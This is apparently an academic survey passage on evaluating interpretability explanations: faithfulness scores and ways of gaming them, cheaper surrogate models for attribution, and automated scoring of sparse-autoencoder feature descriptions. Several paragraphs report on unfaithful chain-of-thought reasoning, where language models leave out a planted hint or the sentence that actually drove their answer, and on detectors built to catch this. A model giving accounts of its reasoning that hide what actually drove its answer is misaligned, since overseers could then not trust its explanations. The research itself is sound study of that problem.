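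Even so, the second evaluator gives the shape 77%, well above chance, because shape and background usually agree and the shape therefore helps to predict what the classifier will do. If the two features always agreed, both explanations would score 100%. *FastSHAP* acknowledges that a surrogate reflects the information that features carry rather than the model's direct dependence on them. A removal test on the classifier itself would give the shape no credit, but it would have to query the classifier on unfamiliar images.

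If a model never made a mistake, its outputs would be identical to the labels, so the two evaluators would be identical no matter which features the model used. The choice between them matters most for models that are often wrong.

### Gaming the scores

Hsia and colleagues tested how easily someone could raise faithfulness scores without improving the explanations. They began with two scores from ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. With f for the classifier's confidence in its predicted label,

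comprehensiveness = f(full text) − f(text without the explanation)

sufficiency = f(explanation alone) − f(full text)

Higher scores are better for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency (the researchers reversed the sign of ERASER's original sufficiency score). They trained a detector to tell whether a text was complete, an explanation on its own, or a text with its explanation removed. They then wrapped the classifier so that it behaved normally on complete texts but reported full confidence on explanations alone and zero confidence when the explanation was missing. If the original confidence was 0.7 on the full text and 0.4 without the explanation, the wrapper raises comprehensiveness from 0.3 to 0.7.

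The predictions and explanations for complete film reviews stayed the same, but the comprehensiveness scores changed greatly:

| Explanation method | Original classifier | Wrapped classifier |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The wrapper reversed the ranking of the three real methods, and random words scored better on the wrapped classifier than any method did on the original. The trick requires control over the classifier, so the designer of an explanation method could not use it on someone else's model. It would also have little effect on a surrogate like FastSHAP's, which is trained using the target's outputs on complete inputs only.

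EVAL-X has a different weakness, which an explanation method can exploit without changing the classifier. Hsia and colleagues took the label the classifier predicted for a review and selected the words in the review that were most characteristic of that label in the training data. The classifier's accuracy was 92.5%.

| Words selected | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVAL-X accuracy | 61.5% | 77.6% | 83.7% | 89.4% | 91.7% | 92.4% |

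A drop of more than 10% from the classifier's accuracy counted as detection, so the trick went undetected with ten words or more. Yet the only information these explanations use about the classifier is its answer, so two classifiers that gave the same answers for different reasons would get identical explanations. An evaluator trained on outputs would probably fail to detect the trick too, since words that predict the label also tend to predict an accurate classifier's output.

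In another attack, they trained four evaluators and selected words that made most of them output the predicted label. A single word per review was enough for 84.0% accuracy on a fifth evaluator that the attack had not used. Changing an evaluator's random seed is therefore not enough to make it independent of an explanation method trained against a similar evaluator.

### Which encodings an evaluator detects

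*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines an explanation as encoding if knowing that the method chose these features helps to predict the label even when the features' values are already known. In the punctuation example, the presence of a full stop leaves the chance of a positive review at 50%, but knowing that the selector chose it raises the chance to 100%.

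EVAL-X easily detects that code because punctuation doesn't help it predict the label. Harder cases involve features that are informative but incomplete. In an example from Puli and colleagues, the input is three fair coins, a, b and c. If c is heads, the label matches a 90% of the time, and if c is tails, it matches b 90% of the time. One explanation uses c to select whichever of a and b the label usually matches, but leaves c out of the selection. An evaluator given only the value of a should predict that the label matches it with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. But the explanation selects a only when c is heads, so the label matches a in 90% of those cases.

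The EVAL-X score here is the average log-probability of the correct label. The hidden information is the mutual information between the selection and the label, given the values of the selected features.

| Explanation selects | Accuracy | EVAL-X score | Hidden information | STRIPE-X score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deciding coin and c | 90% | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| The deciding coin without c | 90% | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
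| Always a | 70% | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always c | 50% | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

Puli and colleagues prove that the explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes, and the top row is an example. But an explanation that encodes can beat ones that don't, as the second row beats the third and fourth. The proof requires scores based on log-probability. With accuracy, which Jethani and colleagues reported, the top two rows tie. ROAR does worse still and gives the second explanation its best possible score, because once the deciding coin is removed, the other two coins carry no information about the label.

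Their alternative, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α × hidden information

STRIPE-X uses α = 20; with a large enough α, every encoding explanation scores below every non-encoding one. The test used images in which a coloured patch determined which of two animal photographs set the label. EVAL-X gave −0.41 to an encoding explanation, which showed the deciding animal but not the colour, and −0.61 to a non-encoding one, which always showed the same photograph. STRIPE-X reversed the order, giving −0.87 to the encoding explanation and −0.61 to the other. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it produced exactly this encoding explanation on every image, so training with random masks had not prevented encoding.

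Puli and colleagues also asked Llama 3, a language model, to judge the sentiment of short reviews and list all the words it had relied on. Each review described a day and a film with one adjective each, and some ended with an instruction to swap the adjectives. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 listed the adjective that applied to the film but omitted the sentence that determined which adjective applied. Its explanations had a STRIPE-X score of −2.78. When two labels are equally common, a non-encoding explanation must score at least −0.69, unless the estimates are wrong.

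Such a heavy penalty can be unhelpful because it ranks "always c", which is useless for predicting the label, above an explanation that always shows the deciding coin. Reporting the EVAL-X score and the hidden information separately would make this trade-off visible. STRIPE-X also needs an additional classifier for each explanation method, because the hidden information it estimates depends on how the method selects features. Comparing eight methods would take about nine training runs instead of one. A large α also magnifies any errors in the estimates.

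### Masks that rarely occur in training

An evaluator has to predict from masks that may not have appeared in its training. If a coin flip decides whether to keep each pixel of a 784-pixel image, the masks keep 392 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14. An explanation that selects 5% of the image keeps 39 pixels, which is 25 standard deviations below the average, so the evaluator has to extrapolate, as it does for L2X's single pixel. L2X's score of 11.4% is plausible, since always guessing "1", the most common digit, would do about as well. But the evaluator might underrate a method that selects 39 well-chosen pixels.

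Other ways of drawing masks give small selections more weight. The surrogate in *FastSHAP* uses the Shapley kernel, which selects k of d features with probability proportional to 1/(k(d − k)).

| How training draws the masks | Share that keep at most 5% of 784 pixels |
|---|---|
| A coin flip for each pixel | Practically 0% |
| Every selection size equally likely | 5% |
| Shapley kernel | 30% |

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, all three would produce the same evaluator. In practice, it makes sense to train mostly on selections of the sizes the test will use. The shape of the selections can still be a problem, because random masks scatter the visible pixels, while many explanations select compact regions.

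Jethani and colleagues measured evaluator error directly on artificial data with 11 features. They trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible selections and used these models as the reference. Each score is an AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher prediction than a random negative one.

| Method | EVAL-X | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 0.774 | 0.798 |
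| L2X | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| INVASE | 0.740 | 0.767 |

EVAL-X ranked the best method first, so its regret was zero, but it put L2X and INVASE in the wrong order. Its error was 0.017 for one and 0.027 for the other, a difference large enough to reverse their true gap of 0.008. On another dataset, its errors for these methods were at most 0.005 and it ordered them correctly. With 784 pixels, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible selections, too many to check, and the errors could be much larger.

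The score on the complete input provides a partial check on the evaluator. If an explanation method doesn't use the true label, its selections cannot, on average, predict the label better than the complete input does. An evaluator that gives them a higher score must be wrong somewhere. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath found selections that scored slightly higher than the complete input for one method on retinal photographs and for another on discharge summaries. The check cannot detect an evaluator that scores small selections too low.

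It also doesn't work for explanations of the true class, since these can leak the label by hiding evidence against it. In one example, a discharge summary reads "denies chest pain" and the patient has a 55% chance of readmission. Without the word "denies", the chance appears to be 80%. On all three datasets, many methods scored higher than the complete input when they explained the true class. The gaps were larger than those due to evaluator error, which suggests leakage was the main cause. Explaining the predicted class instead avoids leaking the true label, though the explanation can still make the prediction look too certain.

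A target model trained on masked inputs, like Madsen and colleagues' language models, needs no separate evaluator. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes such training in its definition of faithfulness. Under this definition, an attribution must predict the effects of a set of changes to the input, and the model's training must have covered those changes.

### Predicting faithfulness directly

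Some recent work trains models to produce faithful explanations, or to judge faithfulness, without running new perturbations for each explanation. DeepFaith trains a network to produce explanations by imitating those from existing methods, after filtering them with ten faithfulness measures. A second training objective rewards a high correlation between importance scores and the effects of removing features, which is essentially faithfulness correlation. *DeepFaith* reports the best overall results on the same ten measures, but because the method uses them to filter its training data, these results are weak evidence of faithfulness in any broader sense.

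Detectors for written reasoning take a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, and output a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be faithful. *SIFT* (2026) defines a faithful chain as one whose described computation actually produces the answer. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they either construct cases where they know the reasoning is unfaithful, for instance by planting a decisive hint that the model does not mention, or ask experts to label examples.

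Constructed cases may not resemble the failures that people find. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares two kinds of constructed cases with human-annotated examples. Cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer carried over to the annotated examples, but those in which researchers had told a model to rationalise an answer did not. A detector trained on rationalisations could do well on held-out rationalisations and still fail on real reasoning.

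In the paper, detectors' overall scores also largely reflected the mix of right and wrong answers. Suppose half of the answers are right, and the reasoning is faithful for 90% of right answers but only 20% of wrong ones. A detector that called reasoning faithful whenever the answer was right, and unfaithful otherwise, would be correct 85% of the time, even though it couldn't tell faithful from unfaithful reasoning within either group. Scoring it separately on right and wrong answers would reveal this failure.

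Automated classifiers can also disagree about the same examples. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which Young applied three classifiers to 10,276 cases, and their estimates of how often the reasoning was faithful differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user, agreement between classifiers was as low as κ = 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

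## Querying a smaller model in place of the target

Perturbation tests on a commercial language model take time and money. LIME, which deletes random words from an input and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs, typically needs about 1,000 queries per explanation. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to shorten a prompt by removing the worked examples that matter least. Explaining the model's answers on 50 test inputs takes 50,000 queries, which cost over $100 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. That can be more than the shorter prompt would save. GPT-4o costs $2.50 per million input tokens, while Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, costs $0.07 and runs on a single consumer graphics card.

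### Screening the small model

Liu and colleagues build explanations from the small model's outputs, but first test on a sample whether these explanations also fit the target:

1. Sample inputs on which the small model and the target give the same answer.
2. Make 1,000 perturbed copies of each, query both models, and build one explanation from the small model's outputs and another from the target's.
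3. Measure the fidelity of each explanation, which is how often its simple model correctly predicts the target's answer on perturbed copies.
4. Accept the small model for this task if its explanations have, on average, at least 90% of the fidelity of the target's own.
5. For every other input, compare the two models' answers. If they match, use the small model's explanation. If not, pay for an explanation from the target.

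For each sampled input, the test in step 4 computes

d = fidelity of the small model's explanation − 0.9 × fidelity of the target's explanation

After each new input, the test updates a 95% confidence interval for the average of d. It accepts the small model once the whole interval is above zero and rejects it once the whole interval is below zero, or if there is no decision after 50 inputs. Checking after every input makes the test more lenient than "95%" suggests. If a small model were exactly at the threshold, the interval would exclude zero by chance at some point in 50 checks about a third of the time, and the test would accept the model in half of those cases. This did little harm in the experiments, where, on average, 98.9% of acceptances were correct and the wrongly accepted models still had over 89% of the target's fidelity.

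The experiments covered two explanation methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, and 12 models with 0.5 to 685 billion parameters. The table shows LIME's results with GPT-4o as the target. The costs are for the best small model on each task, relative to the cost of explaining every input with GPT-4o.

| Task | Fidelity, Qwen 7B's explanations | Fidelity, GPT-4o's own | Ratio | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 2,210 sentences | 89.6% | 91.7% | 98% | 7.1% |
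| 1,321 multiple-choice exam questions | 80.8% | 88.0% | 92% | 17.8% |
| 200 questions with short written answers | 89.4% | 97.7% | 92% | 3.9% |

The main result is that querying smaller models achieves over 90% of the target's fidelity at 9.5% of the cost, averaged over both explanation methods. (The 2025 preprint of *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* put the cost at 11%.) The 9.5% figure excludes the cost of the small models because users can run them on their own machines. If the small models are charged at commercial prices, the average cost is about 12.6% of the target's, even with the best small model for each task.

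Checking that the two models agree before using the smaller one's explanation matters most on hard questions. On high-school chemistry, Qwen 7B's explanations correctly predicted GPT-4o's answers on 58.6% of perturbed copies of the questions, and on 73.4% for questions on which the two models agreed. GPT-4o's own explanations reached 80.4%.

### Producing an explanation and scoring it

In this method, the small model produces the explanation, and the screening measures its fidelity on the target. Running that test on the small model too could use even less compute, but then an explanation that is wrong for the target can get a high score.

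In this example, the target is the spam filter from the removal test. A smaller filter also starts at 0.1, but adds 0.6 for the greeting and 0.3 for the link, and ignores the words "winner" and "prize". Both filters give the full message a score of 1.0. Explanation C gives each feature exactly the amount the smaller filter adds for it. Explanation A is the same as before. The table gives the average output when the most relevant features are removed first, so lower is better.

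| Explanation | Tested on the smaller filter | Tested on the target |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.34 | 0.66 |

C comes out far ahead when tested on the smaller filter, even though its most important feature has no effect on the target. Comparing the two filters' outputs on the full message would not reveal this problem.

### How models can agree for different reasons

Two models can make similar predictions while relying on different features. *Can we Agree?* (2023) calls this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film that shows one crime from four perspectives.

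This is possible when features carry overlapping information, as shape and background do in the bird photographs. If the two always agreed, a model that used only shape and one that used only background would give the same answer for every photograph. Covering up the background would reveal the difference between the models, but testing them on more photographs of the same kind would not.

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) measured how often SHAP explains the same prediction differently for different models. The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 tabular datasets, then compared SHAP's feature rankings for individual cases on which all five models made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the Spearman correlation between two models' rankings was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based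 models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. On census data, one tree-based model relied mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression relied on education, sex and age.

Thackshanaramana used different versions of SHAP for the two kinds of model, which may explain part of the gap between them. With LIME, on five datasets, the gap was 0.08 instead of 0.26. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's linear approximation, which makes different models look more alike.

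### Levels of agreement between language models

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, asked when an open model can be used to explain a closed one. They compared 11 models (55 pairs) from the Qwen, Llama, GPT and Gemini families. Their main benchmark was BoolQ, with 3,270 passages, each with a true-or-false question. They also used WinoGrande (working out what a missing word refers to), ANLI (whether one text follows from another) and RACE (reading comprehension).

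For each BoolQ prompt x, they recorded the log-odds of the answer,

ℓ(x) = log P(true) − log P(false)

They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change, Δℓ. This gave 27,516 attributions per model. They compared models at several levels, using r², the share of the variance in one model's values that a straight-line prediction from the other's explains:

- **Prediction** (observational): do the models have similar log-odds across prompts?
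- **Attribution** (causal): do the same deletions change their log-odds by similar amounts?
- **Mechanism** (structural): do the same deletions have similar effects inside the models, and do the models pay attention to the same sentences?
- **Cross-level**: do one model's internal measurements predict the other's attributions?

Prediction and attribution need only the probabilities of a few likely output words, which some commercial services provide. The study left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because they don't provide any probabilities. The internal measurements were possible only for five open models.

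A model's log-odds depend on its final internal state z and on the direction v that separates "true" from "false". The effect of a deletion is therefore

Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ × ‖v‖ × cos(Δz, v)

where Δz is the change in the internal state. Two models may have internal changes of similar size, ‖Δz‖, but different directions, so that a sentence supports "true" in one model and "false" in the other.

| Level | Measurement | Median r² on BoolQ |
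|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Log-odds of the answer | 0.72 |
| Attribution | Effect of deleting a sentence | 0.45 |
| Attribution | Effect of deleting a word | 0.17 |
| Mechanism | Average attention to each sentence | 0.90 |
| Mechanism | Size of the internal change | 0.84 |
| Mechanism | Direction of the internal change relative to v | 0.20 |
| Cross-level | One model's attention and another's attributions | 0.002 |

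Neither similar predictions nor similar internal measurements guarantee similar attributions. Random variation between runs explains little of the difference in attributions, since even the noisiest pair of models could have reached an agreement of about 0.91 on sentence deletions. Across all the benchmarks, agreement on predictions was higher than agreement on attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons.

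Two of the high values are partly superficial, because deleting an instruction from the prompt changes every model's internal state a lot, which raises the agreement on the size of the change. With only sentences from the passage included, this agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.60. On those sentences, the size of the internal change in one model explained 43% of the variance in the size of another model's attributions, so internal measurements can help estimate how much a sentence matters, but not which answer it supports.

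The value for predictions is high mainly because the models usually give the same answers. Suppose the log-odds in both models average 3 when the right answer is "true" and −3 when it is "false", with a standard deviation of 1.5 around each average. Even if the models' variations around these averages are unrelated, r² is 0.64. Chlenski and colleagues removed this effect by analyzing "true" and "false" prompts separately and keeping only those that both models answered correctly. Agreement on predictions fell to about 0.2, while agreement on attributions was 0.56 for "true" and 0.51 for "false". Predictions were still useful for choosing between small models, because pairs that agreed more on predictions also tended to agree more on attributions (a rank correlation of 0.94 across the 55 pairs).

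### Why the two results differ

"Over 90%" and "0.45" measure different things:

| | Liu and colleagues | Chlenski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Random combinations of deletions | One sentence or word at a time |
| Score | How often the explanation predicts the target's answer, relative to the target's own explanation | r² between the effects of each deletion |
| Inputs | Those on which both models give the same answer | All prompts with usable probabilities |
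| Model pairs | Those that pass the screening | All 55 |

The choice of score alone can produce a large difference. Suppose two models classify a film review as positive if its total is above zero. Both start at −2.5 and add the following amounts for four words:

| Word | Target | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 4 | 4 |
| "brisk" | 1 | −1 |
| "funny" | 1 | 1 |
| "strange" | −1 | 1 |

Both models give the full review a total of 2.5. Across all 16 combinations of the words, both models answer positive exactly when "superb" is present, so an explanation copied from the small model predicts all of the target's answers and has a fidelity of 100%. But r² between the two columns is only 0.47, and the explanation has the wrong sign for "brisk" and "strange".

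Dividing by the target's own fidelity can also make weak explanations look good. For sentiment, a pass mark of 90% of GPT-4o's fidelity is 82.5%. If deleting words left GPT-4o's answer unchanged in 83% of the copies, an explanation that gave every word an importance of zero would pass, because it would always predict the original answer. A random baseline shows how much this matters. When Liu and colleagues used explanations to remove worked examples from GPT-4o's prompts, small models' explanations let them remove 55% of the examples on average, compared with 60% for GPT-4o's own explanations. The ratio is about 91%, but removing examples at random already achieved 46%, so the small models' explanations delivered only about two-thirds of the improvement over random that GPT-4o's did. For finding deliberately misleading examples, they delivered over 90% of that improvement on all three tasks.

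Input selection explains a smaller part of the difference. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only the prompts that both models answered correctly, the median agreement on attributions rose from 0.45 to 0.59.

How closely a smaller model matches the target also depends on the task. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, also deleted one sentence at a time, but used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs while ignoring irrelevant ones. They measured how each deletion changed the probability of the answer that Llama 70B had given. Llama 70B's attributions had a correlation of 0.88 (r² = 0.77) with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.94 (r² = 0.88) with those of an 8-billion-parameter one. On BoolQ, the median r² between Llama 8B and three larger Llama models was only 0.45.

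Agreement on attributions is the more relevant result for scoring explanations on a small model, because removal tests measure the effects of deletions. If r² is 0.45, an explanation that perfectly reproduces the target's effects has a correlation of only 0.67 with the small model's effects, while one that reproduces the small model's effects has a correlation of 1. The test therefore favours explanation methods that use the small model. Neither paper measured how well small models rank explanation methods.

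### Choosing what to check on the target

An average r² hides large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues found that Qwen 14B was much better at explaining GPT-4o when Qwen's answer depended strongly on a single sentence. They measured this dependence by how much deleting one sentence from the passage could weaken Qwen's answer. In the third of prompts where the dependence was strongest, the two models had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other prompts. In that top third, choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question matched GPT-4o's most influential sentence 63% of the time, and chance was 29%.

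Computing this dependence requires no queries to the target, so it is a useful addition to comparing answers. Qwen's confidence in its answer could not replace it, because the models did not choose the same sentence more often when Qwen was more confident. The dependence measure worked less well when the answer was "false". The answer was often "false" because the passage didn't mention something, which deleting any one sentence cannot reveal. The measure also did not account for most errors that Qwen did not share. In those cases, Qwen and the target agreed on the most influential sentence only 40% to 49% of the time, even in the top third by dependence.

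Another approach is to let the small model choose which parts of the input to test on the target. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel score every sentence with a small model, keep the highest-scoring ones, and measure their effects again with the target on the shortened text. For long texts, the computation relative to testing every sentence on the target is approximately

α² + (size of the small model / size of the target)

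where α is the fraction of sentences kept. Keeping 10% and using an 8-billion-parameter model for a 70-billion-parameter target takes 0.01 + 0.11, or about 12%. *Focus-LIME* (2026), from the same team as the screening method, likewise uses a small model to narrow down a long text and the target to produce the final attribution.

The final scores then come from the target, but only for the sentences that the small model kept. When Liu, Kandpal and Raffel kept Llama 8B's top ten sentences on HotpotQA, these included 85% of the sentences with unusually large effects on Llama 70B. As in attribution patching, researchers can test a random sample of the discarded sentences on the target. They could also use this sample to correct the small model's scores statistically.

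## Scoring descriptions of internal features with language models

Testing a description of an internal feature, such as "dates in legal documents", requires using it to predict where the feature will be active. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 predict a neuron's activity on every token (a word or piece of a word). This takes a lot of computation, so later work has used simpler questions instead.

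Most of this work now describes features from sparse autoencoders, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a language model's activity at one layer as a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then reconstructs the original activity from that list. In the simplest version, with x for the original activity and h for the long list,

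h = max(0, Wx + b), and x ≈ Dh + c

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping h mostly zero. Each entry of h is a feature, and the matching column of D is the direction in which that feature shifts the model's activity. One autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, has 131,000 features, but fewer than 60 are active on a typical token.

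People cannot write and check descriptions for so many features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) showed 40 excerpts of 32 tokens on which a feature was active to Llama 3.1 70B, and asked it for a short description. A scorer, either the same model or another one, then tests the description on new excerpts.

### Five scores for one description

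EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" would be too broad. The table shows how a scorer given this description might respond to four made-up excerpts.

| Excerpt | Highest activity | Detection: does the feature occur? | Fuzzing: is the marked word right? | Embedding: similarity to description | Surprisal: gain from description |
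|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| please don't stop now | 8 | Yes | "stop": yes | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| they won't stop talking | 6 | Yes | "stop": yes | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| the bus stop closed | 0 | Yes | "bus": no | 0.58 | 0.4 |
| we ate lunch outside | 0 | No | "lunch": no | 0.20 | −0.1 |
| **Score** | | 75% | 100% | 0.75 | 1.00 |

**Simulation** is the original method of Bills and colleagues. The scorer predicts the feature's activity on every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activity over all tokens together. A scorer that predicts the same activity for all three occurrences of "stop" gets a correlation of 0.78 over these 16 words.

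In **detection**, the scorer predicts only whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt. It wrongly labels the bus stop excerpt as active, so it gets three of the four excerpts right.

In **fuzzing**, some words in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer judges whether they fit the description. The marks are on the words where the feature is active in active excerpts, and on random words in inactive ones. The scorer gets everything right here because the random mark fell on "bus" instead of "stop". Fuzzing therefore tests whether a description identifies the right words more than the right surroundings.

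**Embedding** uses a small model to turn the description and the excerpts into vectors, then measures how similar each excerpt is to the description. The score is the AUROC. It is 0.75 here because the active excerpt is more similar to the description than the inactive one in three of the four possible pairs.

**Surprisal** measures how much the description helps a language model predict an excerpt:

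gain = log p(excerpt | description) − log p(excerpt | "Various unrelated sentences")

The score is again the AUROC. "Stop" is easy to guess after "bus" even without a description, so the gain there is small. The broad description gets a perfect score for a reason unrelated to the feature.

If a second unrelated excerpt replaced the bus stop excerpt, simulation would rise to 0.99 and the other four scores would all be perfect. Random inactive excerpts are usually unrelated in this way, because few of them contain the word in question. Paulo and colleagues suggest choosing inactive excerpts on which a feature with a similar direction in D is active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 50 such excerpts per feature alongside 50 random ones. It also has two language models score each other's descriptions.

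### Cost and agreement with people

The table gives the costs and human agreement for four of the scores. The costs are from the 2025 paper and, except for embedding, are for Llama 70B. The token counts are each cost divided by $0.34 per million input tokens, the approximate rate used for those costs.

| Score | Cost per 100,000 features | Tokens per feature | Rank correlation with human ratings |
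|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 or $18,700, depending on how it is run | 106,000 or 550,000 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 20,000 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 17,000 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | about $50 | (much smaller model) | 0.32 |

Surprisal had a correlation of 0.34. Prices change quickly, so the ratios are more useful than the dollar amounts. Simulation costs 6 to 32 times as much as detection, partly because it needs a number for every token instead of one answer per excerpt. Embedding costs about a twelfth as much as detection.

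The human ratings covered 81 descriptions and 700 excerpts. With 81 descriptions, the 95% interval is roughly 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and 0.43 to 0.72 for detection. Fuzzing is probably closer to human ratings than embedding or surprisal is, but its lead over simulation and detection could be due to chance. Human ratings are also an imperfect reference, because people can only judge a description against the excerpts they see. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings therefore applies here too.

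Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with each other on 800 descriptions, using 100 active and 100 inactive excerpts for each description. The table shows Spearman's correlation between the scores.

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

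Fuzzing and simulation both depend on finding the right tokens, while the other three methods depend more on the excerpt as a whole. Measured against simulation, fuzzing is a much better proxy than detection and costs about the same. Some of the disagreement with simulation comes from errors in the simulation. On 100 features, using the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator raised fuzzing's correlation with simulation from 0.69 to 0.75 and detection's from 0.31 to 0.38.

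Individual features show what each score misses. One description, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise a marked "is" as a linking verb, but linking verbs are common and the feature was active in only some of the sentences that contained them. Another feature responded to parts of web addresses. Its description scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could recognise a web address but could not identify which parts of it activated the feature.

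### Ranking the models that write descriptions

These correlations compare the scores of individual descriptions, but someone choosing an explanation method wants to know which model or procedure writes the best descriptions on average. Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions written by three language models and by people, who described only 100 features. The table gives the median scores.

| Descriptions written by | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
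|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| People | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

Llama 8B ranks last on all four scores, but first place varies. Llama 70B ranks first on fuzzing, Claude on detection, and people on the other two. With simulation as the reference, choosing by fuzzing has a regret of 0.07, meaning that Llama 70B scores 0.07 below the best on simulation. The top three differ by only 0.01 on fuzzing and detection, so these two scores are more useful for ruling out the weakest model than for choosing among the rest.

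Another comparison varied the excerpts shown to the model that writes the descriptions. Descriptions written from only the excerpts with the highest activity had a median fuzzing score of 0.73, compared with 0.76 for a random sample of active excerpts and 0.77 for a sample spread evenly over levels of activity. They also scored lowest on detection, but they scored highest on embedding, with 0.70 compared with 0.66 and 0.68. A researcher who relied on embedding to save money would have picked the procedure that scored worst on fuzzing and detection.

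A feature related to the word "buffer" shows why the choice of excerpts matters. Llama described it from the top excerpts as something that separates or protects. Its description from a broader sample also mentioned "buff" and "Buffy", a television character. The broader description scored 0.93 on detection and the narrower one 0.74. But for another feature, the broader sample led to a vague description about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, while the top excerpts led to one about food that scored 0.89.

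The scores also depend on the scorer. With Llama 8B instead of 70B as the scorer, the median score fell from 0.76 to 0.70 on fuzzing and from 0.74 to 0.70 on detection. Comparisons between explanation methods should therefore use the same scorer.

### Testing what a feature does

All five scores test whether a description predicts when a feature is active, and none tests what the feature does to the model's output. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in its summary of Bills and colleagues' work. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. The description "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

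*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested descriptions GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. One test checked whether a neuron was active on all the texts that mentioned the described concept, and only on those. The other intervened on the neuron to check whether it carried that concept in the model's computation. Even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates on the first test, and in the second, the neurons had little or no causal effect of the described kind.

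Paulo and colleagues' *intervention scoring* measures causal effects with a language model as the scorer. It works as follows:

1. Take 30 prompts and cut each one at the first token on which the feature is active.
2. Let the model continue each prompt by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature's activity increased.
3. Measure how much more likely the scorer finds the description after reading the altered continuation than after reading the normal one.

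The score is

S = average over prompts of [ log p(description | altered text) − log p(description | normal text) ]

Suppose increasing the "stop" feature makes the model write more verbs ending in "-ing", as in "stop talking". The scorer might give the description "verbs ending in -ing" a probability of 2% after a normal continuation and 8% after an altered one, and this increase contributes log 4, or about 1.4. The description "the word 'stop'" would contribute about zero, because the feature is active on that word but does not make the model write it.

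A strong enough intervention on any feature would make the model write the same words every time, which would be easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at the same intervention strength, measured by how far the intervention shifts the model's output probabilities. Finding the right strength for each feature takes extra runs of the model. The scorer was a small model with 8 billion parameters.

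At a fixed intervention strength, features from trained autoencoders scored higher than random directions, and real descriptions scored higher than shuffled ones. Many features with poor fuzzing scores had effects that were easy to describe. One increased the number of words about reputation in the model's output, but its detection score was only 0.6. Overall, intervention scores were slightly negatively correlated with fuzzing scores, so fuzzing can't replace testing a feature's effects. However, the two scores applied to different descriptions of the same features, because the intervention test used descriptions Llama wrote from each feature's effects on the output.

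*From Input to Output* (2026) introduces DAFI, an agent that separately describes what activates a feature, how the feature affects the output, and how the two are related. Each description gets its own score. Producing all three uses about 760,000 tokens per feature, more than 40 times as many as detection uses to score one.

### Rules that never read the description

The test's design can also reveal the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their descriptions. Each run has 20 active and 5 inactive excerpts, and the score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups. A scorer that always answered "yes" would be right on 80% of the excerpts but have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

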